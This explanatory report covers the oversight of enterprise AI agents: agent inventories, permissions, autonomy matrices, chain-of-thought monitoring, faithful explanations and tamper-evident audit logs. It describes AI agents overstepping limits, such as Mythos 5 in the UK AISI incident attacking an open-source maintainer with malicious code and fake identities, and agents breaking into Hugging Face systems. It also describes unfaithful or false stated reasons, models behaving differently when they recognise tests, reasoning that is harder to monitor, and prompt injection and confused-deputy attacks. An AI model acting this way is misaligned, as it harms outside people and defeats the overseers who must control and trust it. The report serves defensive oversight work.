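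The estimate can also be too high. If one list mainly covers servers and the other mainly covers laptops, few agents will be on both. With an overlap of 40 instead of 60, the formula gives 240 agents. Failing to recognise the same agent under two names also raises the estimate, as does leaving retired agents in the registry.

The formula cannot account for agents that have no chance of appearing on either list, such as one that runs in a supplier's cloud with the supplier's own credentials. Unapproved agents are also likely to be missing from both lists, so the company should probably treat 20 as a minimum.

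The estimate can also correct other percentages that an incomplete list inflates. Suppose 114 of the 120 registered agents have a named overseer, which the company reports as 95%. Assuming no unregistered agent has one, the true share is 71% if the company has 160 agents in total and 57% if it has 200.

A company should also report coverage separately for agents that make security-relevant decisions. An inventory might contain 140 of 160 agents but only six of the ten that can change who has access to the company's systems. Overall coverage would be 87.5%, but coverage of those ten agents, which is more important, would be 60%.

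### Surveys of unknown agents

Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports the results of a January 2026 online survey, which received 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

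The body of the announcement says that 82% of organisations "have discovered previously unknown agents in the past year", although the headline implies that they have unknown agents now. Half of that group, 41% of all respondents, had made such discoveries several times. The summary of the full report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), refers to "shadow AI agents". Neither text includes the question respondents answered.

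The 82% figure depends partly on how hard organisations search, because a company that never looked for unknown agents would not count towards it. A company that found one in March and registered it the same day would count, even if it has no unknown agents today. The figure also does not show how many agents organisations found or what share of their agents had been unknown.

In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence that they could see their agents, which the Alliance considers a contradiction. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents were confident and had found an unknown agent (82% + 68% − 100% = 50%). Some of them may be overconfident, but others may be confident because their searches work.

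In the survey, unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and platforms for large language models (47%), followed by bought software with built-in automation and workflows that developers had created (40% each). Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, so many registries and lists of active keys probably include agents that nobody uses any more.

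Another Cloud Security Alliance survey report, commissioned by the identity software company Strata, also describes limited discovery of agents and widespread use of credentials that rarely change. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a figure from the security company Reco. That figure counts AI tools, some of which may only answer questions, so it does not measure the share of agents that are unknown.

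## Does the agent stay within its limits?

An inventory lists what each agent may do, but an agent can still have permissions nobody meant to give it or attempt actions its owner has forbidden. The resulting damage depends largely on the kind of limit the organisation has set.

### Instructions, permissions and approvals

| Limit | Example for the alert agent | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction** | Its prompt tells it never to isolate the mail server | The model itself |
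| **Permission** | Its account cannot change firewall rules | The access system |
| **Required approval** | The staff directory holds each request to disable an account until an analyst agrees | The directory, then the analyst |

An instruction works only if the model applies it correctly. If the model mistakes the mail server for a laptop, it will isolate the server and break the rule without any sign that it has. A permission or a required approval still holds in that situation, because separate software enforces it regardless of why the model made the request.

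OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, calls instructions alone "a weak defense". In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the project's files contain instructions to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The project's own rules can block both changes. The agent may still propose a harmful fix, but its permissions don't allow it to put the fix into use.

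Staff can mistake an instruction, which tells an agent what to do, for a permission, which controls what it can do. Anthropic reports four incidents in cybersecurity tests where its model Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An approval rule is also only an instruction if the alert agent's prompt tells it to ask an analyst before disabling an account but its key lets it disable accounts without approval.

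Permissions are also too coarse to prevent every error. The alert agent needs permission to isolate computers, and the access system cannot check whether a particular isolation is correct. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that pays invoices renews an expiring subscription. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a new contract. If the renewal required approval, an approver who read the request properly could catch this. The organisation has to test separately whether approvers do so.

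### Recording what the agent may do

Nobody can say whether an agent exceeded its authority unless someone has written that authority down. Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, published in August 2026, is a table for this purpose with one row for each workflow. It has its own scale of autonomy, which differs from those of IMDA and Feng and colleagues:

- **L0:** a person does all the work.
- **L1:** the AI advises and drafts, and a person acts.
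- **L2:** the AI acts, but a person approves each action first.
- **L3:** the AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- **L4:** the AI acts alone, and a person audits its work afterwards.

The security team sets a level for each class of action: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. Write covers changes that the AI can reverse in the same system, while Delete covers those that it cannot reverse or that need a saved copy. A row for the alert agent, turned on its side, might look like this:

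| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Handling security alerts, starting when the monitoring software raises one |
| Autonomy by action class | Read: L4. Write: L4 to close alerts, L3 to isolate up to 30 computers a day, L2 to disable accounts |
| Accountable person | Head of security operations |
| Gate | An analyst approves each request to disable an account, can reverse any isolation, and checks 100 closed alerts a month |
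| Residual risk and safeguard | The agent could close an alert about a real intrusion; the monthly check may find it |
| Re-evaluation trigger and expiration | A missed intrusion or a new model version; expires after six months |

The entry for residual risk shows that the safeguard is weak, because a random check of 100 closed alerts will very probably find none of the five missed intrusions. The head of security operations now has to either accept that risk or pay for a better check.

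Closing an alert, isolating a computer and disabling an account all count as Write because the agent can reverse them. But a wrongly closed alert can still do lasting harm. The class of an action is therefore a poor guide to the harm it can do, so whoever fills in the row has to describe that harm under residual risk.

The matrix also covers agents that read untrusted content, since an attacker can hide instructions in it. For these agents, actions whose mistakes would be serious should be at L2 or lower, or have tighter limits. The alert agent reads file names and other text that an intruder may have written. The analysts do not have time to approve every closure, so the company would probably choose a tighter limit, such as requiring approval to close alerts about administrators' accounts.

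A row in Zeltser's matrix limits the agent only once someone changes the agent's settings to match it. Zeltser suggests checking a sample of rows against the actual settings and tracking how long any mismatch lasts. When a row expires, permissions above L2 drop to L2 until the accountable person renews them. These rules are sensible, but the example rows use invented values, and Zeltser gives no results from organisations that have used the matrix.

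### Four measures

Once the company has recorded what the agent is allowed to do, it can calculate how closely those limits fit the agent's work and how often the agent runs into them. The figures below are also invented.

| Measure | Calculation | Alert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unused permissions | Permissions not used in 90 days ÷ permissions granted | 28 ÷ 40 = 70% |
| Actions checked when they happen | Actions that software checked against current policy just before they ran ÷ all actions | 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5% |
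| High-impact actions that need approval | High-impact actions that wait for a person ÷ all high-impact actions | 100 ÷ 120 = 83% |
| Out-of-bounds attempts | Attempts to exceed the agent's authority ÷ all attempts | 50 ÷ 10,050 = 0.5% |

**Unused permissions** add risk without helping the agent do its work. The company should remove most of the 28, though it may keep a few for emergencies. The percentage of unused permissions treats them all as equal, so a permission to delete logs counts the same as one to read a calendar. It also depends on how finely the software divides permissions. If the company replaced all 40 with a single administrator role that the agent used every day, the percentage would fall to 0% even though the agent could do far more.

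**Checks at the time of the action** matter because an agent's authority can change while it is running. Suppose the access system checks the agent's right to close alerts only when the agent starts up each morning. If the head of security operations withdraws that right at noon, the agent can go on closing alerts until it restarts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a customer support agent with this flaw. After an attacker takes over one of its components, the agent can still use account-management functions because the system relies on an old decision to allow them. The agencies recommend that a central system verify every request.

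The count of all actions should come from the systems that the agent changes, because a gateway that checks requests has no record of actions that bypass it. If the agent carried out 10,000 actions and only 500 went through the gateway, the gateway's records would show that it checked 100% of them.

**The approval share** depends on which actions the company counts as high-impact. The company counts the 100 requests to disable an account and 20 isolations of servers that customers rely on. The agent isolates servers without approval, so the share is 100 ÷ 120, or 83%. If the company counted only disabled accounts, it would report 100%. If it added 480 closed alerts about administrators' accounts, it would report 100 ÷ 600, or about 17%. The company should settle the definition before it calculates the share. The agencies advise that people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.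 Requests that an analyst has set to approve automatically do not count as waiting for a person. With 70 of the 100 disable requests approved this way, the share falls from 83% to 25%.

**Out-of-bounds attempts** include those that software blocked and those that succeeded. OpenAI advises recording the attempt, the policy decision and the effect, so that responders can tell blocked attempts from successful ones. Suppose software blocked 47 of the alert agent's 50 out-of-bounds attempts. The three that succeeded matter most, but they are the hardest to count because the software that should have blocked them did not flag them as violations. Someone has to compare the agent's completed actions with its recorded authority to find them.

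The rate is hard to interpret on its own. It may rise because a new model behaves worse, because an attacker is manipulating the agent, or because the company has removed permissions that the agent used to rely on. An agent with permission to do everything would have a rate of 0%. Repeated attempts also distort the rate. For example, 40 of the 50 attempts could come from one alert on which the agent kept retrying the same forbidden action, so the company should also report how many separate cases involved an attempt.

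### The confused deputy

An agent can do serious damage without exceeding any of its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an organisation whose agent approves purchases and deals with suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses the tool to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these actions under the trusted agent's own account, which makes them look legitimate and delays detection.

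Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with high privileges uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. It can happen without a break-in. In another of the agencies' examples, an employee outside the IT group asks a software-update agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee's do not.

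The rate of out-of-bounds attempts could be zero in both cases. Checking every action against policy would not help either if the policy covers only what the agent may do. The check also has to cover who requested the action and what that person may do. OpenAI recommends records that connect the person or system that started a task with the agent, its action and the result. A company could measure the share of high-impact actions that have such a record.

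The problem is harder for the alert agent, because it acts for the company without an employee requesting each action. An intruder could set off false alerts about an important server so that the agent isolates it. The agent would be acting within its authority, and the log would show an ordinary isolation. Requiring approval before the agent isolates a server would prevent this, and the daily limit of 30 isolations would restrict similar attacks on other computers.

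### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that its staff had run a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. To measure the models' full abilities, they had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty task description also made the challenge appear impossible without going beyond its intended scope.

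In 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The rate varied greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer recognised the danger and refused to approve the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions it catalogued, but it judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

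AISI had none of the three kinds of limit in place. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only to download tools. It had not restricted their network access to the sites they needed, and it did not require anyone to approve what they did online. The open-source project's own approval step was the limit that held. AISI had also isolated the agents from its other systems, but no agent tried to break through that barrier, so the incident does not show how strong it was.

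In a simulation of the incident, explicitly prohibiting the attack made it much less frequent but did not eliminate it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the simulation without internet access and edited the summary of earlier work from which the model continued its task. With 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 still went ahead with the attack in every sample. When they also added a section explicitly prohibiting the attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples (12%).

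The prohibition clearly helped, but it did not reliably stop the model. With only 25 samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. Operators would also normally put such a rule in the main instructions or the user's request, where the model might follow it more often.

The same experiments suggest that asking an agent about its rules is a poor test of whether it will follow them. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models frequently went ahead with the attack in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. A company that asks its alert agent whether it may isolate the mail server, and gets the right answer, has learned little about what the agent will do during a difficult task.

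### What a clean test proves

Suppose the company tests the instruction about the mail server in 300 simulated alerts, and the agent never breaks it. If the agent's true violation rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no violations is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. A rate much above 1% would probably have produced at least one violation, but the test cannot rule out a rate of 1%.

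By the rule of three, if there are no violations in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The last column below applies that limit to 10,000 similar cases.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible rate | Violations in 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 10 |
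| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But the company would need about 30,000 trials without a violation to claim, at this level of confidence, that the agent breaks the rule no more than once in 10,000 cases.

By the same rule, the 44 clean runs in the AISI incident establish little. The five models averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%.

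Trials are often less independent than they look. If the company runs each of 30 scenarios ten times, and the agent nearly always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 300 trials provide little more information than 30 would. The AISI runs affected one another directly. UK AISI found that later agents discovered and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

The test cases must also resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real alerts put the agent in a difficult position, such as a task it cannot complete within its limits, and it breaks the rule in 30% of those. Its overall violation rate is then 0.3%, so a test of 300 typical alerts has about a 41% chance of finding no violations. A test of 300 difficult alerts would almost certainly find some. UK AISI likewise suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break limits, although some agents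 broke them even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party in 60% of samples, while Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer. But the later models also recognised much more often that the scenarios were tests of their conduct. The lower rates may therefore be due to better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

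A model can also stay within its limits only because crossing them is impractical. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code in these scenarios, but its reasoning for holding back mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might do worse where the obstacles are smaller. Suspecting that a scenario is fake can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. GPT-6 Astra went ahead in 32% of samples, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it might act differently when it treats the consequences as real.

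UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. An organisation's own limits are also easier to verify when they hold however the agent behaves. To test the approval rule for disabling accounts, an engineer can use the alert agent's credentials to try to disable a dummy account without approval, first directly and then through each of the agent's other tools. If the directory blocks a request, it should keep blocking it until someone changes the settings. The company can repeat this test in a few minutes after each change, whereas retesting the instruction about the mail server would take another 30,000 trials for each new model version.

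## Can anyone tell why the agent acted?

An agent can stay within all its limits and still make a wrong decision. When the alert agent asks to disable an account, an analyst has to judge whether the request is justified, and she will probably start with the agent's explanation. Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require explainability. But people use the word "explanation" for three things, and an agent can provide one without the others.

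### Evidence, stated reasons and internal process

Suppose the alert agent closes an alert about a login from Portugal and writes that the employee is travelling for work.

| Kind of explanation | In this case | What it is good for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence and rules** | The login record, a travel booking and the rule that staff may log in while travelling | Checking whether the decision was right | Does not show which items affected the decision |
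| **Stated reasons** | "The employee is travelling for work" | Seeing quickly what to check | May be false, or may not be why the agent acted |
| **Internal process** | The calculations in the model that led from this input to closing the alert | Finding what caused the decision | Researchers can interpret only parts of it |

A stated reason can be false, if the employee is not travelling, or unfaithful, if the booking had no effect on the decision, for example because the agent closes every alert about Portugal. A reason can also be faithful but false, as when the agent relies on a booking that the employee has cancelled. An analyst reviewing one alert mainly needs to know whether the reason is true, while an engineer predicting how the agent will treat next month's alerts also needs to know whether it is faithful.

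The model's internal process would show whether its stated reasons are faithful, but that process is hard to interpret. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes methods that compare a model's written reasoning with activity inside the model, and notes that a match may cover only part of the computation. A company that rents its model from a supplier usually cannot look inside it, but can still test the stated reasons from outside.

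### Changing an input

An engineer can test whether the agent's stated reason is faithful by changing one fact in a recorded alert, running the agent again, and checking whether the decision and the explanation change together.

| | Decision changes | Decision stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Remove a fact the agent cited** | The fact mattered, as the reason implied | The fact was not needed for the decision |
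| **Change a fact the agent did not mention** | The reason left out something that mattered | No sign of a hidden influence |

The agent may decide differently on identical input, so the engineer has to run each version several times. If the agent closes the alert in 19 of 20 runs with the travel booking and 4 of 20 without it, the booking clearly mattered. If it closes the alert in 19 runs with the booking and 18 without it, the booking made little difference. That doesn't prove the agent's stated reason was unfaithful, since another fact, such as a manager's note about the trip, may have been enough alone. The engineer should then remove both the booking and the note.

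*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unfaithful reason. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

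They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, most of them yes-or-no predictions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Five other AI models saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, once without its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

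Normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain is 5 ÷ 20 = 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide. The models' own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. But about 5–15% of explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. For the larger models, the figure was typically 6–9%.

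*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found a less favourable result for mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help five other models predict what the Qwen models would do. The study tested explanations from only those two models, but investigating a wrong isolation is more like this task than like answering a yes-or-no question about a patient. A company should therefore test explanations of its agent's mistakes separately, since a good average over routine alerts could hide poor explanations of the errors.

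### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, often a second AI model, can read these steps for signs of misconduct. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which this text can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

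- The model justifies an answer it has already settled on. Testers add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it when the hint changes the answer.
- The model needs the extra steps to reach its answer, but the words do not describe the computation. Testers alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether performance falls as expected.
- The model hides information in its choice of words. Testers paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance falls.

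A model's readable reasoning can be a poor guide to what influenced its answer, and this problem is well documented. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models frequently used a hint without mentioning it, or kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer something about a model's behaviour from what the monitor is allowed to see. A common score, defined in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), multiplies the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 90% of cases with the behaviour and clears 80% of those without it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none.

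*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, October 2025) found that several frontier models scored highly on two components of monitorability: whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning, and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the output. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's written reasoning compared with earlier models.

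OpenAI had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, monitor Astra from its reasoning alone, its actions alone, or both. With only the reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing, which left the monitor without the evidence it needed. In one set of health questions, the testers' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change, which would mislead an analyst as well.

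When the monitor saw only the actions, it did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding forbidden actions. Seeing the reasoning too still improved monitoring substantially overall. An organisation should therefore keep using written reasoning where it is available, but not let any safeguard depend on it, and should repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

Other developers report mixed results. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind considers its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remains legible. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. The three companies use different tests, so these results do not show whose model is easiest to monitor. None of the companies reports a full set of faithfulness tests. However, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)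 used published faithfulness tests to compare two models, taking 30 responses with each change to the prompt and 30 without.

### Does the explanation help the overseer?

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if the analyst judges no better after reading it. A company can test whether she predicts the agent's next decision more accurately, and whether she rejects more wrong actions without also rejecting more right ones.

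*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) ran the first kind of test with yes-or-no general knowledge questions. People and AI judges predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question better when they had seen its explanation of the first answer. The gain averaged about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one. Step-by-step reasoning helped no more than a justification the model wrote after answering. The test used old models such as GPT-4, so the size of the gain may differ for current agents.

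Predicting a decision is different from judging whether it is right. An analyst may learn that the agent always isolates computers that copy files at night, and still not notice that one of them is the backup server.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this second ability in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave people science and mathematics problems that were generally too hard for them to solve, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

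| What the group saw | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Full written reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The paper concludes that written reasoning also persuades people regardless of whether the answer is correct, but its figures do not support this, because written reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

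Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other explanation, although they accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it. Asking analysts whether they find an explanation helpful is therefore a poor way to test it.

Other experiments found that explanations can mislead. In a tutoring task, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning made people more likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions. The effect may depend on experience. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience who read a text explanation switched from their own choice to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for experienced users. A company should therefore run these tests with its own analysts.

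Better access to evidence seems more promising. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on an AI's verdicts about factual claims, and let them open the two documents behind each verdict. Participants used the documents more than any other source of information. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they relied on the AI, but 83% of those without a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those who had one. An explanation can therefore reduce checking even if it doesn't change how often people rely on the AI.

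### What overseers ask to see

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that graded student tests, and then to design a better interface. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers. Most began by grading every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating.

Participants wanted to know how confident the AI was, where it tended to do well or badly, and which parts of an answer had decided the grade. They also wanted filters to find the cases that most needed attention. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade, since their job was to look for errors, not to grade again. A similar screen for the alert agent might highlight the decisive log entries and list closed alerts about administrators first.

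These are reasonable requests, but nobody tested whether the designs helped people find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) did test a new interface for agents that use computers, and its 12 participants found errors faster. But finding errors faster may not make people more accurate. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a review of research on how people read agents' records, describes an error-finding interface that raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

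A grader can see the student's answer, but a security analyst may see only what the agent chose to look up. Most of the information participants requested about the AI would also come from the AI itself.

### Evidence that does not come from the agent

If the agent misreads a log, that mistake can produce both a wrong request and a convincing reason for it. An approver who reads only the request can check whether the reason fits the action, but not whether the reason is true. The agent may also misrepresent what it did, a risk that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list.

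Missing evidence is harder to notice than false evidence. Tsegai and colleagues found that missed attacks were strongly associated with incomplete evidence gathering. This matters for tools like the one in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which collects evidence from several systems and drafts a report, while analysts make the final decision. The tool removes repetitive work, but an analyst who reads only the draft cannot tell what the tool failed to look up.

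The approval screen should therefore fetch a few standard records directly from the systems that hold them, regardless of what the agent has retrieved. For a request to disable an account, these might be the employee's recent logins, the results of the second login check and any approved travel. *ContextBuddy* (2025) suggests a way to present such records. The alert-investigation tool it studies shows analysts evidence for and against each type of intrusion without recommending one.

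A second AI model could also review the request, but it should work in a separate context, because Tsegai and colleagues found that review in the same context as the original investigation could add errors instead of correcting them. Even a separate reviewer cannot detect missing evidence if it receives only what the first agent collected.

### A plausible reason that the log contradicts

Suppose the alert agent asks to disable an accountant's account. It writes that she logged in from Lisbon at 09:10 and failed the second login check, which suggests that someone has stolen her password. The analyst finds this convincing and approves the request, so the accountant cannot run the payroll.

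According to the identity system's log, the accountant passed the check at 09:10 on her registered phone. According to the agent's record, its search for the result timed out and returned an empty field. The agent therefore gave a failed check as its reason when it had found no result. It may have treated the missing result as a failure, but nobody knows exactly what happened inside the model.

If the logs include what each tool returned, an engineer can fill in the correct result and rerun the case 20 times. If the agent asks to disable the account in only one run, the missing result probably caused its decision. The agent's stated reason was false but roughly faithful, and the engineer should make the agent report failed searches instead of guessing. If it still asks in 18 runs, something else caused the decision, perhaps the accountant's access to payroll. The stated reason was false and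 unfaithful, and repairing the search would not prevent the next mistake.

One line from the identity system, shown beside the agent's reason, would have given the analyst enough to reject the request without any of this.

### The contradiction rate

A company can measure how often this happens:

Contradiction rate = decisions with a stated fact that an independent record contradicts ÷ decisions with a stated fact that an independent record can confirm or contradict

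*ReUseIt* (2025), a study of agents that use websites, proposes a similar check that alerts the user when an agent's summary does not match the state of the page.

Suppose 80 of the month's 100 requests to disable an account contain at least one checkable fact, and the records contradict six of those requests. The contradiction rate is 6 ÷ 80 = 7.5%, although with so few cases the long-run rate could be from about 3.5% to 15%. The company should also report the 20 requests it could not check. Records cannot contradict an agent that writes only "suspicious behaviour", so vaguer reasons would make the rate look better. The company could prevent this by requiring the agent to list each fact with the record that supports it.

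Comparing a stated reason with the records does not prove whether the decision was right. Suppose four of the six requests whose reasons the records contradict are among the month's ten wrong ones. Analysts who investigate all six will find four errors with little work. The other six wrong requests give reasons that are true or too vague to check, and some may leave out a decisive fact, such as an approved trip.

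The measure is especially useful for closed alerts, because software can compare the listed facts with the records for all 9,500 closures, while analysts have time to check only a sample. An analyst still has to review the mismatches, since the record may be wrong. For example, a clock may be set to the wrong time zone, or an intruder may have altered the log.

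## Can a past decision be reconstructed and repeated?

An engineer could trace the alert agent's mistake about the accountant's account because the company had kept a record of the search that timed out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Such records let people reconstruct a decision and help them test whether the agent would make it again.

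### What the audit trail must hold

Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou (2026), in *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making*, a research review, divide the record of an agent's work into three parts. The evidence is the information behind a decision. The decision trace covers what the agent did with that information, including its tool calls and the checks on them. The outcomes are what happened afterwards. For the accountant's account, the trail might look like this:

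| Part | Item | Entry | Source other than the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Inputs | The alert about a login from Lisbon, and the staff record | Monitoring software, staff directory |
| **Decision trace** | Who delegated the task | Monitoring software, on behalf of the head of security operations | Monitoring software |
| | Versions | Agent, instructions, tools and model | Deployment system |
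| | Tool calls and results | Search for the second login check; timed out, empty field | Gateway between agent and tools |
| | Policy checks | Request held for approval under version 3 of the policy | Staff directory |
| | Approval | Which analyst approved which account, and when | Staff directory |
| **Outcomes** | Result | Account disabled at 09:14, restored at 11:40; payroll late | Staff directory, payroll team |

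Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou distinguish a complete trace, which contains everything an auditor needs to reconstruct the decision, from a sufficient one, which also shows that the agent had good enough grounds for it. The accountant's trace is complete because it includes the empty search result, but that result also shows that the grounds were insufficient.

The audit trail should hold the evidence itself or a fixed reference to it, because a summary by the agent would repeat anything the agent misread. A link to a live database is not enough either, because the staff record may have changed since the decision.

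The inputs to an agent's decision can include messages from other agents. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) cites an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. A list of one agent's actions would not show which of those messages had influenced that agent.

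The items in the table come from several systems, so entries for the same alert need a shared identifier. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes security teams that fail to reconstruct an agent's work because the logs are incomplete, unstructured and scattered across systems.

The company also has to keep the records long enough. In another of Goli's cases, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but the affected agency received notice only on 10 September, 84 days later. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have had the logs of the incident by then.

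### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An attacker who takes over an agent could use it to erase the evidence, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies therefore advise organisations to give agents no write access to logs, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Separate software, such as the gateway between the agent and its tools, should write the log entries.

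Administrators and intruders may still be able to change a log, so the company also needs a way to detect changes. A common method is a hash chain, in which every log entry contains a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code that software computes from data, and changing even one character gives a different code. If someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 51.

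Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash. To guard against this, the company can compute the hashes with a secret key that the agent and its operators do not have, or regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain with a secret key in 500 trials that changed, deleted, reordered or forged entries, and detected the tampering every time. Each log had only ten entries, and no trial removed entries from the end, which would leave the remaining chain intact. Comparing the log with the latest hash held by an outside party would reveal such a removal.

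### What a sealed log cannot show

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, but not that the entries were true or that none were missing.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that a hash chain can verify a falsified record. They used one harness, the software that runs a model, calls tools for it and usually also writes the log. In 28 runs, they made the harness falsify its record by either leaving out a reply from the model or adding a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified all 28 records. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

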